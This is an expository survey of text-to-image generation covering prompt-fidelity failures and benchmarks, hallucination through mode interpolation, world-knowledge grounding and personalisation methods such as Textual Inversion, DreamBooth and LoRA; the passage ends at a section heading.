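One cause of mismatches between image and prompt is the text encoder. Many generators use CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions within large batches. Recognising which things are in a picture is usually enough to find its caption. A batch rarely contains both "a red cat and a blue box" and "a blue cat and a red box", so CLIP's vectors carry only weak information about which colour goes with which noun. CLIP also cuts off any prompt after 77 tokens.

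Cross-attention can then mix up descriptions that the encoder kept separate, because nothing in its formula ties "blue" to "box". If a position inside the box puts a weight of 0.5 on "box", 0.3 on "red" and 0.2 on "blue", the box will probably come out closer to red than blue. Objects go missing in a similar way, when two nouns attract attention in the same region and only one of the objects forms there. The early steps settle the layout, so the missing object rarely appears later.

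Sparse captions add to both problems. They omit counts and seldom say which object is on the left or what is absent. A model is therefore trained on few examples of how "no" should change a picture, and the word "dog" in "no dog" still makes a dog more likely to appear. Lettering goes wrong for other reasons. The encoder splits text into tokens that often span several letters, so the network gets little direct information about spelling, and small strokes may be lost when the image is compressed into the latent.

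### Measuring prompt fidelity

CLIPScore, an early automatic measure, calculates the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt. It inherits CLIP's weakness with word order, so swapping the colours of the cats and the box may barely change the score. The score is also a single number, so it doesn't show what went wrong.

*GenEval* (2023) replaced the single number with an object detector that checks whether the named objects are present. It reported much better agreement with human judgements than CLIPScore on prompts that combine several things. Its 553 prompts cover single objects, pairs, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and colours assigned to each of two objects. The detector outlines each object, CLIP classifies the colour inside the outline, and a rule judges position by comparing the coordinates of the objects' bounding boxes. The rule fails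 on scenes like a suitcase under a table, where the two boxes overlap even though the picture is right.

Question answering is more flexible. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".

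The cats can serve as an example of the first approach, with five checks:

1. The picture shows cats.
2. There are exactly two.
3. They are red.
4. There is a blue box.
5. The cats are to the left of it.

Suppose each of the five checks passes 90% of the time, independently of the others. The average score is 90%, but only 0.9⁵ = 59% of pictures pass all five. Another 33% fail exactly one check and still score 80% under averaging. The share that pass every check matters most to a designer who needs the picture as described, while a researcher looking for the weak skill learns more from the separate results.

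Measured results come close to this arithmetic. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at each length from three to ten parts. With rewritten prompts, human checkers judged that Qwen-Image, the best model in the study, got 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each part independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, the model would be expected to get 38% of whole prompts right.

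Kamath and colleagues also propose an automatic score, Soft-TIFA, based on the probability of the right answer to one question about each part of the prompt. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates how many parts are right, and the geometric mean is supposed to reflect the whole prompt. The team checked the scores against human verdicts by measuring how often a correct picture scored above an incorrect one. It did so 94.5% of the time with the geometric mean, 92.4% with VQAScore and 91.6% with TIFA.

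The geometric mean is still more lenient than all-or-nothing scoring. If four parts get a probability of 1 and the fifth gets 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.40, even though the picture is wrong. This may partly explain why Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on this measure when people judged that it got only 31.0% of prompts fully right. The geometric mean is good for ranking pictures but gives a poor estimate of how often a model succeeds.

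### Tests that have worn out

GenEval no longer reliably measures whether an image matches its prompt. When it appeared, it agreed with human judgement on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 new human annotations and found that the gap between its scores and people's had widened with nearly every generation of models. Its detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, so it can miss a correctly drawn table that stands alone. The results table gives percentages, and every column except the last uses the original prompts.

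| Model | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, human | GenEval 2, parts right (human) | GenEval 2, whole prompts right (human) | Whole prompts, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
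| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

Gemini's automatic score is lower than Qwen-Image's and Bagel's, but people rank it first. The error for Gemini is 17.7 points, while papers often claim progress from gains of two or three points on GenEval. The test is also close to its ceiling, since the four newest models in the table all score at least 94.8% by human judgement when their prompts are rewritten. Developers can train models directly for the test, as they did with Flow-GRPO. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) reach 0.97 with an estimated fifth of an earlier method's training compute.

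Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't stop the drift. VQAScore agreed well with human judgements on generators older than the model that answers its question, and less well on each later one. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer in an unfamiliar kind of picture. *DynEval* (2026) shows examples in which TIFA and the long-prompt test DPG-Bench score the content wrongly. In other examples, EvalMuse, a scorer trained on 40,000 human ratings, makes mistakes on negation and counting, which generators also handle poorly. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has a second, unrelated judge answer the same GenEval 2 questions, a sensible precaution that helps show whether a gain depends on one judge's quirks.

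Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, built a much harder test of 801 prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. A picture scores zero if it fails any of the easy questions, such as whether there are dice and whether their tops are visible. Otherwise, the strict score counts the picture only if it passes every hard question, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. For most hard questions, the judge first draws boxes or lines on the picture, and a program counts or measures them. On 117 such questions, agreement with people rose from 68.4% when the judge only looked at the picture to 91.5% when it drew the boxes or lines.

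| System | Lettering | Quantity | Spatial | Overall, strict | Overall, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev (open weights) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 19.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 | 48.9 |
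| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 | 56.1 |

The first three columns of figures are strict scores. Hu and colleagues picked prompts that current models find difficult, so the numbers are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests. Many prompts also require reasoning before the model can draw anything. The scoring leaves out pictures in which the judge can't locate the objects. This happens more often with weaker models, which may inflate their scores somewhat.

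### Better captions, longer prompts and stronger encoders

Recaptioning addresses the cause in the training data. A vision-language model writes a long description of each training picture, including the number of objects, their colours, their positions and any lettering. The generator then trains on these descriptions, often mixed with some of the original captions so that short prompts still work. The denoising loss stays the same, but "two", "red" and "left" now predict something about the picture. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) credit the very detailed, human-written captions in the ImageInWords dataset with significantly better generation.

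A model trained on long captions works best with long prompts, but most people type short ones, so developers have a language model expand the prompt first. On GenEval 2, this raised the share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev followed in full from 15.3% to 29.5%, but Gemini gained only 1.3 percentage points. Some expanded prompts exceeded CLIP's 77-token limit, though the endings that were cut off mostly described style.

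The benefit of rewriting a prompt depends on which model rewrites it. On GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2.5 had a strict score of 14.9 without rewriting, 15.1 with PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to rewrite prompts, and 33.0 with the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, came on prompts that call for a calculation, presumably because the language model had worked out the answer and written it into the prompt. The strict score for spatial prompts fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A rewritten prompt can specify how many dots each die should have, but the image model still has to put the dice in the right places.

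Stronger language encoders can also help images match the prompt. In *SelfEval* (2023), human evaluators found that diffusion models with T5, an encoder trained on text alone, followed prompts better than those with a weaker encoder. More recent designs use a whole vision-language model. In *JoyAI-Image*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) feed the prompt to an eight-billion-parameter model and pass the vectors from its last layer to the image generator. They first train this model further on 3.4 million spatial examples (distances, positions, camera movements) and 1.4 million examples of turning a terse request into a detailed one. They also add training data with long texts to improve lettering.

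### Intervening while the picture forms

A-STAR and similar methods correct the attention weights during generation, without further training. At an early step, the program finds the regions of the image where attention to "cats" and "box" is strongest and measures how much they overlap. It then adjusts the latent slightly to reduce the overlap and continues denoising.

Suppose "cats" has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the left, middle and right thirds of the picture, and "box" has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding the smaller weight in each third gives an overlap of 0.9. If the correction moves the weights to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for "cats" and 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 for "box", the overlap falls to 0.25 and each object has room. The method requires an extra backward pass through the network at every corrected step. It can't ensure the right number of cats, because both cats share the single word "cats".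 It also can't ensure they are on the correct side, because the overlap would be just as low if the cats and the box swapped places.

Layout planning sets the number and position of objects before the image is drawn. A language model turns the prompt into a list of rectangles, such as two for cats in the left half and one for a box in the right half. The generator then draws each object inside its rectangle, either because it was trained to accept such lists or because the program confines each word's attention to the matching area. Rectangles work well for objects that stand apart, but much less well for objects that overlap, such as two cats wrestling.

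GPT-6 Astra took planning to an extreme on GenOlympiad. It wrote a web page whose code placed every element by coordinates, so the number of objects didn't depend on an image generator. It scored 40.8 on quantity, against 17.1 for Nano Banana Pro, the best of the ordinary image models. Astra also had internet access and is a strong reasoner, so planning alone doesn't explain its score. Its pictures were also plainer, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

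### Generate, check, revise

Another remedy is to check each picture, since the generator is unreliable. The system makes a picture, asks a vision-language model a list of questions about it, and uses the failed questions to rewrite the prompt, edit the picture or start again from new noise. If a model gets a prompt right 36% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts is right with probability 1 − 0.64⁴ = 83%. Repetition alone helps less than this in practice, because 36% is an average over easy prompts that nearly always work and long ones that almost never do.

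The checker also has to recognise when a picture matches the prompt. Hu and colleagues measured a 31.6% error rate for a judge that only looks at the picture. If a prompt comes out right 30% of the time and the judge makes errors at that rate on good and bad pictures alike, just 48% of the pictures it accepts are right. With the 8.5% error rate of the judge that draws boxes first, the figure is 82%. That accuracy requires many readings by the judge, an average of 59.5 per picture in GenOlympiad's full procedure.

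### When the prompt leaves things open

Every remedy so far relies on the prompt to describe what the user wants. Most prompts leave nearly everything unspecified, and rewriting fills the gaps with guesses. GenEval 2 checks the image only against the original prompt, so an invented sunset doesn't lower the score even if the user hates it. Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 regular users, and 55% reported frequent frustration with the number of attempts they needed.

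A system can respond to an underspecified prompt by guessing, offering several different pictures, or asking a question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected usefulness of the best picture the system can offer with the answer, minus that of the best picture it can offer without it. Suppose a user wants a photograph with probability 0.6 and a drawing with probability 0.4, and the right medium is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing "photograph" is worth 0.6 on average, so asking is worth 0.4. If the same odds apply to an oak or a pine table, but the wrong wood lowers the picture's value by only 0.05, asking is worth 0.02 and the system should just guess.

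The user could settle the first point without a question by choosing between two pictures, one in each medium. But with five open details and two options for each, covering every combination would take 32 pictures, compared with five questions. Varied output therefore suits prompts with one or two open points, or people who know what they want only when they see it. It also requires a generator that still produces variety, which preference training tends to reduce.

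Hahn and colleagues built three assistants that ask the user up to 15 questions before Google's Imagen 3 generates the picture. One lists the things that might appear, estimates the probability and importance of each, and asks about those that are both important and uncertain. The most successful assistant chose its questions using only the conversation so far and some written principles for good questions. In tests on photographs from the COCO dataset, a simulated user answered its questions from a description of a target picture, and VQAScore rose from 0.298 to 0.775. Two of the similarity measures levelled off after about ten questions.

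People also ranked the results by closeness to the target. The paper reports that the assistants' pictures beat the one made without questions in over 80% of cases, but each ranking contained three pictures from assistants and one made without questions, so an assistant's picture would come first 75% of the time by chance. For content, the picture made without questions came first in 18% of COCO cases and 22% of ImageInWords cases, not far below the 25% expected by chance. The assistants did better on style than on content.

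Those assistants followed written instructions, whereas Pranav M R and colleagues trained theirs. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, a small language model, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it included in its final prompt. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so training had improved the model's questions, not its guesses.

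When the trained assistants could choose when to stop asking questions, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Their questions were also longer, by 22 to 37 words each in the tests with a fixed number of questions.

In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, users of the trained assistant matched a reference photograph significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. These participants could see the photograph, so every question had a definite answer. Someone who starts with a vague idea may not know how to answer until they see a picture.

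## Getting facts right

If someone prompts an image generator with "a glass of water left overnight at −10 °C", a picture of liquid water would do well on most tests of prompt fidelity, because it shows everything the prompt mentions. It would still be wrong, because the water would almost certainly have frozen by morning.

This picture should meet three separate requirements. It should match the prompt, so it needs a glass and not a bowl. It should be physically and anatomically plausible, so the glass shouldn't float above the table and a hand holding it shouldn't have six fingers. It should also agree with facts the prompt doesn't state, such as the freezing point of water. Errors of this last kind are harder to spot than a sixth finger, because liquid water looks normal to a viewer who doesn't know the temperature.

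Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to respect such facts "world-knowledge grounding" in *KnowVis*, a benchmark from the video and image company KlingAI. They contrast the prompt "a red sphere on a table", which mainly tests whether the sphere and table appear, with "a convex lens converges parallel light rays", which also requires the generator to get the optics right.

### Why generators invent things

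Some errors come from missing or rare training examples. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that diffusion models fail to learn concepts with fewer than about 10,000 training pictures. Recent things are even harder, and *FAGER*, a 2026 paper on fact-checking generated pictures, gives the iPhone 17 Pro as an example. A model whose training data predate a phone can only guess what it looks like from older phones.

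Generators also produce impossible pictures even when training examples are plentiful. Aithal and colleagues trace some of these pictures to mode interpolation. A mode is a cluster of similar training examples, and a generator interpolates when it produces something between two clusters, where there are no examples.

They first showed this with single numbers instead of pictures. They drew 50,000 training values from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 lies ten standard deviations from the nearest centres, so it practically never occurs. They trained a diffusion model on these values and generated 100 million new ones, some of which fell in the gaps between clusters. More training data reduced the number of these values. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer values fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2.

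The cause lies in the last denoising steps, where the network has to work out which cluster a noisy value came from. Suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 remains, and treat the clusters at 1 and 2 as single points. For a noisy value x between them, the best guess at the clean value is

1 + 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 1.5)/0.01))

This gives 1.01 at x = 1.45 and 1.99 at x = 1.55, so the correct output rises by 0.98 while the input rises by only 0.1. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve, so it might output 1.4 or 1.6 here, which falls in the gap between clusters. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the exact one, no values fell in the gap.

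Aithal and colleagues next trained a model on small black-and-white pictures with separate columns for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared in half the training pictures and never twice in one picture, yet about 5% of the generated pictures repeated a shape. The blending occurred in the network's internal representation, not between pixels. A model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers, which Aithal and colleagues regard as the same kind of error as the repeated shapes. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the numbers, because nobody can calculate the exact best guess for a photograph of a hand.

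In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by deliberately making the network's predictions smoother, and more values fell in the gaps. They then added a penalty for excessive smoothness to the training loss. The table gives the percentage of faulty pictures with and without this penalty for a model that works on pixels and one that works on latents.

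| Pictures | What counts as a fault | Pixels | Pixels, with penalty | Latents | Latents, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Missing, extra or malformed fingers | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Playing cards | Wrong number, colour or type of symbols | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Three shapes | Repeated, missing or misplaced shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Chessboards | Illegal position | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

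The penalty helps much less in latent models, which most current generators use. The rates are also rough, since the unpenalised rate for hands was 11% in another experiment in the same paper. They come from small models trained for each test, not commercial generators. Bhosale and colleagues say that detecting such faults reliably in natural pictures remains an open problem.

A system can also try to catch these faults during generation. Aithal and colleagues measured how much the predicted final picture changed over a range of denoising steps, since an unstable prediction suggests that the model is generating something between clusters. Filtering on this measure removed 80% of the faulty pictures and kept 81% of the good ones in a test on about 130 pictures of hands that they had labelled themselves. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead attributes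 the faults to local instability in the learned space of pictures, which gains spurious dimensions. A filter based on that idea matched or beat the earlier one, so the cause of the extra fingers is not settled.

Neither account explains the glass of water. Pictures of liquid water in a glass are very common, so a generator that draws one stays well within its training data. The generator lacks a link between knowledge expressed in language and the picture. A language model can readily output the fact that water freezes at 0 °C, but the denoising network learned from captioned pictures how to use the encoded prompt, and few captions include the temperature.

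Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting 240 prompts to state the relevant facts as visual instructions. The share of fully correct pictures rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. It doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% for prompts that depend on recalling an unstated fact, and rose from 13.2% to 26.3% for prompts that require reasoning. The generator could therefore draw some of the things it had failed to infer, but 59.2% of the pictures were still not fully correct even with the facts spelled out. Yu and colleagues point out that rewriting also changes how many instructions the generator has to follow, so the gain can't be attributed only to stating the facts.

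### Testing world knowledge

The best-known test is WISE. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, wrote 1,000 prompts in 25 subdomains of cultural common sense, reasoning about time and space, and natural science. A vision-language model, originally GPT-4o, rates each picture for consistency with the intended meaning, realism and aesthetic quality. The score combines the three ratings, so a handsome picture gets some credit even if it is wrong. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists these results, where 1 is the maximum:

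| Domain | Janus-Pro-7B | Qwen-Image | GPT-Image-1 | Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Time | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Space | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Biology | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Physics | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Chemistry | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

WISE no longer separates the best models. *ToolArtist* (2026) reports a WISE score of 0.87 for Nano Banana Pro, slightly below its predecessor's, although Nano Banana Pro does far better on harder tests. T2I-FactualBench, another early test, covers concepts that require specialised knowledge in several domains. *Unify-Agent* (2026) cites results from both tests as evidence that generators lack explicit knowledge of the world, but criticises such tests for measuring the gap without offering a way to close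 it.

Later benchmarks replace the overall rating with a checklist. WorldGenBench, as *ToolArtist* describes it, lists what a knowledgeable viewer would expect for each prompt, such as the right clothing, architecture, livestock or coastline for a region. KnowVis goes further and ties its questions to single facts. A language model proposed prompts for 240 narrow points of knowledge, and software and then people filtered the prompts down to 1,622. A picture passes only if it satisfies every required question, a stricter version of the question-based scoring that tests of prompt fidelity introduced. A second set of 550 human-written prompts covers more open-ended requests.

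The judge in KnowVis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, receives background facts with each question, so it needn't rely only on its own knowledge. Yu and colleagues compared its answers with people's on 480 pictures from six generators. The two agreed on 94.5% of questions and 88.1% of whole pictures. The published precision and recall imply that people rejected 297 of the 480 pictures (62%) and that the judge accepted 44 of those. The judge accepted 214 pictures in all, so about one in five of its acceptances was wrong.

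A second run of the same judge with the same settings matched human verdicts on only 83.5% of whole pictures, but none of the ten generators moved more than two places in its ranking. Ordinary measures of prompt fidelity had a rank correlation with human verdicts of at most 0.25 in any of the three broad domains, compared with at least 0.88 for the KnowVis questions.

Nano Banana 2 came first in KnowVis and Midjourney V7 came last, despite Midjourney's strong scores for aesthetics. KlingAI's own model came ninth out of ten, so the company doesn't seem to have biased the test in its favour.

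On GenOlympiad, the test of deliberately difficult prompts, image generators' world knowledge has improved more slowly than their other skills. The knowledge questions cover flags, time differences and current air quality. Between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score for lettering rose from 11.4 to 30.4 out of 100, while the score for world knowledge rose only from 3.9 to 6.8. Hu and colleagues found that their automatic checks agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions.

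Scores for factual accuracy depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave GPT Image 2 an average of 8.80 out of 10 for real-world fidelity. On GenOlympiad, the same model's strict score for world knowledge is 5.4 out of 100. A designer making everyday requests will get results closer to the first score, but neither score is a general error rate.

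### Supplying the missing facts

Several remedies add knowledge from outside the generator, and a system can run them in sequence:

1. A language model reads the prompt and infers what the picture should show.
2. If it lacks a fact, it searches for text or reference images.
3. It passes the generator a fuller prompt, along with any reference images the generator can use.
4. A checker compares the result with a list of facts and sends back the failures.

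For the glass of water, the first step is enough. The language model infers that the water has frozen and produces the prompt "a glass of solid, cloudy ice with frost on the outside". The generator was trained on many images of ice, so it can draw this without any information about freezing points.

Such rewriting has produced large gains on WISE. The method in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* raised Qwen-Image's score from 0.62 to 0.89, level with Nano Banana, and its chemistry score from 0.40 to 0.88. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the scores before rewriting come from the official leaderboard and those after it come from the paper's own tests. On GenOlympiad, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 6.8 to 17.8 for world knowledge and from 8.1 to 25.0 for physical consistency. PromptEnhancer-32B, the specialised rewriter,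 left the world-knowledge score at 6.8.

A language model can't work out by reasoning alone what a phone released after its training looks like, or what today's air quality is, so it has to search. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) describes a language model agent trained to look things up before the generator starts. On a benchmark called KnowGen, Qwen-Image alone scored 14.98. A search workflow without the trained agent raised this to 22.91, an agent trained on examples to 28.15, and further training with rewards to 31.52. About half of the gain therefore came from adding search, and the rest from training the agent to search better. On WISE, the same agent raised Qwen-Image's score from 0.62 to 0.77, a smaller gain than prompt rewriting achieved in the other paper. One likely reason is that WISE mostly tests established knowledge, which a good language model already has.

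Some products now include search. Yu and colleagues ran Nano Banana 2 with web and image search, which may have helped it rank first, but they didn't test it without search. The same model also has the highest strict score for world knowledge among ordinary image models on GenOlympiad, at 13.9. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code and had internet access, scored 27.5. Search can also introduce errors, since a web page can be wrong and a reference photograph can show the wrong model of phone.

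The last step catches errors that the earlier ones miss. *FAGER* (2026) has a language model list the facts a prompt implies, corrects the list against reference images from benchmarks and Google Image Search, and turns it into questions with expected answers. For "a molecule of ethanol", a suitable list would include two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. In the paper's ethanol example, VQAScore gave the incorrect pictures higher scores, presumably because they still looked like molecules. The questions a picture fails are used to guide its revision. *FAGER* reports that repeated rounds made pictures more accurate, but a mistake in the list would steer the revision towards the same mistake.

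### Where a plausible error is costly

Labels and connections carry most of the information in a diagram, and image generators are worst at these. Yu and colleagues found that models usually drew the right objects but often got relations, formulas, arrows and labels wrong. For example, a diagram may show a lens correctly but have the rays cross in the wrong place, and the students who need the diagram are the least able to notice the error.

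Hu and colleagues report that GPT-Image-2 gets 74.6% on GenExam, which draws on school and university subjects such as history, music and biology, and that Nano Banana Pro passes 53.7% of the items in MathGen, a test of mathematical pictures. On GenOlympiad's harder prompts for circuits, molecular structures and sheet music, the best image model has a strict score of 25.6, while GPT-6 Astra scored 45.5 by writing code. Code for a chart or circuit has the further advantage that a person can inspect and correct it line by line.

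Automatic judges have trouble with the same material. Yu and colleagues found that their judge made mistakes about coordinates and sometimes passed a picture that contained one correct item alongside incorrect duplicates. In a mathematical drawing, it approved the labelled focal points of a curve after misreading their position on the axis. A system that relies on such a judge to check its diagrams will miss some of the most important errors.

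Maps and historical scenes pose a similar problem. A generated map can have convincing coastlines and a border that never existed, and a picture of a battle can combine uniforms from different decades. Checklists like WorldGenBench's can test for clothing, landmarks and readable labels, but they miss any detail that nobody listed. The dispute over historical accuracy and demographic diversity is separate from these accidental errors, because it concerns what developers should choose to do.

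A medical image may need to match a particular patient as well as anatomy in general. If a model fills in a blurred region of a scan with healthy tissue, the result may be anatomically correct but hide a tumour. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* presents its correction method as promising for anatomical consistency in medical imaging. That would rule out a duplicated organ but not the invented healthy tissue. Error rates for generated maps, historical scenes and medical images are not well established, and they can't be inferred from the rates for hands and chessboards.

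### Fiction and art

Much of what people ask for is meant to be untrue, and a generator that corrected every departure from reality would be useless for these requests. An artist painting a dream may want water that stays liquid at −10 °C, and a children's book may need a whale in the sky. Blending between clusters, known as mode interpolation, can also be useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not all mode interpolation produces hallucinations, and cites work that uses it to create wanted combinations absent from the training data.

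How accurate an image needs to be depends on what the person will use it for. Under the rating instructions for KnowVis, an error in the central facts can outweigh an attractive picture when a task depends heavily on knowledge. In a more open-ended task, they allow good presentation to partly make up for a minor slip. Even fiction usually keeps most facts right. A novel set on an ocean liner in 1912 may invent the passengers, but it still needs the right kind of ship.

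Generators aren't especially good at fiction either when it contradicts typical training images. GenOlympiad includes prompts that reverse common sense, such as a football team that celebrates because it got the lowest score. The best image model has a strict score of 27.8 on these. The same tendency to produce typical pictures leads generators to show liquid water at −10 °C and to make the lowest-scoring team look sad. Better knowledge could therefore improve both factual and fictional images, provided that the system can detect when a prompt departs from fact deliberately.

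Prompts often don't say what the image is for. "A medieval surgeon at work" could be for a textbook or a fantasy game, and asking the user which would settle which facts matter. But someone who later sees the game art without its context may still take it for history, and even a reliable record of where the picture came from wouldn't show whether the scene is accurate.

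## Reproducing a particular person, object or style

Personalisation makes a model reproduce a particular person, object or style from a few example images. It is useful when the target is too specific to describe in a prompt. For example, if someone asks for a picture of their own dog on a beach and describes it as a small brown terrier with one white paw, the generator will draw a different dog that fits the description. Subject fidelity is how closely a personalised image resembles the person or object in the example images.

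A longer description isn't enough to make a generator reproduce a particular object. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) showed paid annotators four pictures of an object and asked for a description, of at most 12 or at most 30 words, that would let an artist recreate it. Generators given these captions reproduced the most prominent features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The captions also made it harder to put the object in a new scene, perhaps because the generator responded to the long description rather than the requested setting.

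### Learning one new word

Textual Inversion, the method Gal and colleagues proposed, leaves the generator unchanged and adds one made-up word, S*, to its vocabulary. A text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each token, so the method only has to find a suitable vector v for S*:

v* = argmin over v of E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖² ]

This is the ordinary denoising loss, with a caption c such as "a photo of S*". The procedure has four steps:

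1. The program gives S* the vector of a rough description, such as "cat".
2. It calculates this loss for one of the user's three to five pictures.
3. It adjusts v to reduce the loss and keeps every other number in the model fixed.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, 5,000 times in the original experiments, which took about two hours on two V100 processors.

The user can then write "an oil painting of S*" or "S* on the beach". Prompts without S* give the same results as before. Gal and colleagues also used a small, diverse set of pictures to learn a replacement for the word "doctor", which produced doctors of more varied gender and ethnicity.

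The method is limited because a single vector has to encode everything about the subject, and the frozen network may be unable to render some of it. Gal and colleagues report that the method often captured an object's general character but not its precise shape. It also failed to place two learned objects side by side.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained all layers of the generator itself on three to five photographs captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. The word "dog" lets the model apply what it has already learned about how dogs sit, run and look from behind. In a test on five subjects, similarity to the real subject (maximum 1) was 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. The model sometimes made a backpack cylindrical when it was labelled "can".

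Training on so few pictures has two side effects. The model gradually forgets what other dogs look like, and it starts to repeat the poses in the photographs. DreamBooth counters both with a class-preservation loss. Before training, the original model generates about 1,000 pictures for the prompt "a dog", and the program then trains on these alongside the user's photographs:

L = E[ w_t·‖x̂(α_t·x + σ_t·ε, c) − x‖² + λ·w_t′·‖x̂(α_t′·x_pr + σ_t′·ε′, c_pr) − x_pr‖² ]

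Here x̂ is the network's estimate of the clean picture, x is a photograph of the user's dog, and c is the caption "a [V] dog". The second term computes the same error for x_pr, one of the generated pictures, using the caption c_pr, "a dog". The factors w weight the noise levels, and λ sets the importance of the second term.

Suppose λ is 1, the weights are 1, and the errors are 0.06 on the user's dog and 0.04 on other dogs, for a total of 0.10. An update that cuts the first error to 0.02 but raises the second to 0.10 increases the total to 0.12, so training moves away from it. Without the second term, the same update would look like a large improvement.

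The extra term reduced the average similarity between randomly generated members of the class and the user's subject from 0.664 to 0.493. Training took about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on one A100 processor.

### Storing only the change

DreamBooth produces a separate copy of the model for each subject. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB, so copies for 100 subjects would take up 200 GB.

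Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it for language models, and developers of image generators adopted it later. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 8, A turns 1,000 inputs into 8 numbers, and B turns those 8 numbers into 1,000 outputs. A and B have 8,000 parameters each, so training adjusts 16,000 parameters instead of 1,000,000. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the total number of inputs and outputs. The reduction therefore grows with the size of the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million.

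Training also needs less memory, because the program keeps running averages of the gradients only for the parameters it adjusts. For the language model GPT-3, *LoRA* reports a threefold reduction in processor memory. After training, the program can add BA to W₀, so generation is no slower than before. However, the change to each matrix can respond to only eight directions in its input. This seems to be enough for most subjects, since *A Survey on Personalized Content Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the quality as comparable to full fine-tuning.

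### Reference pictures as input

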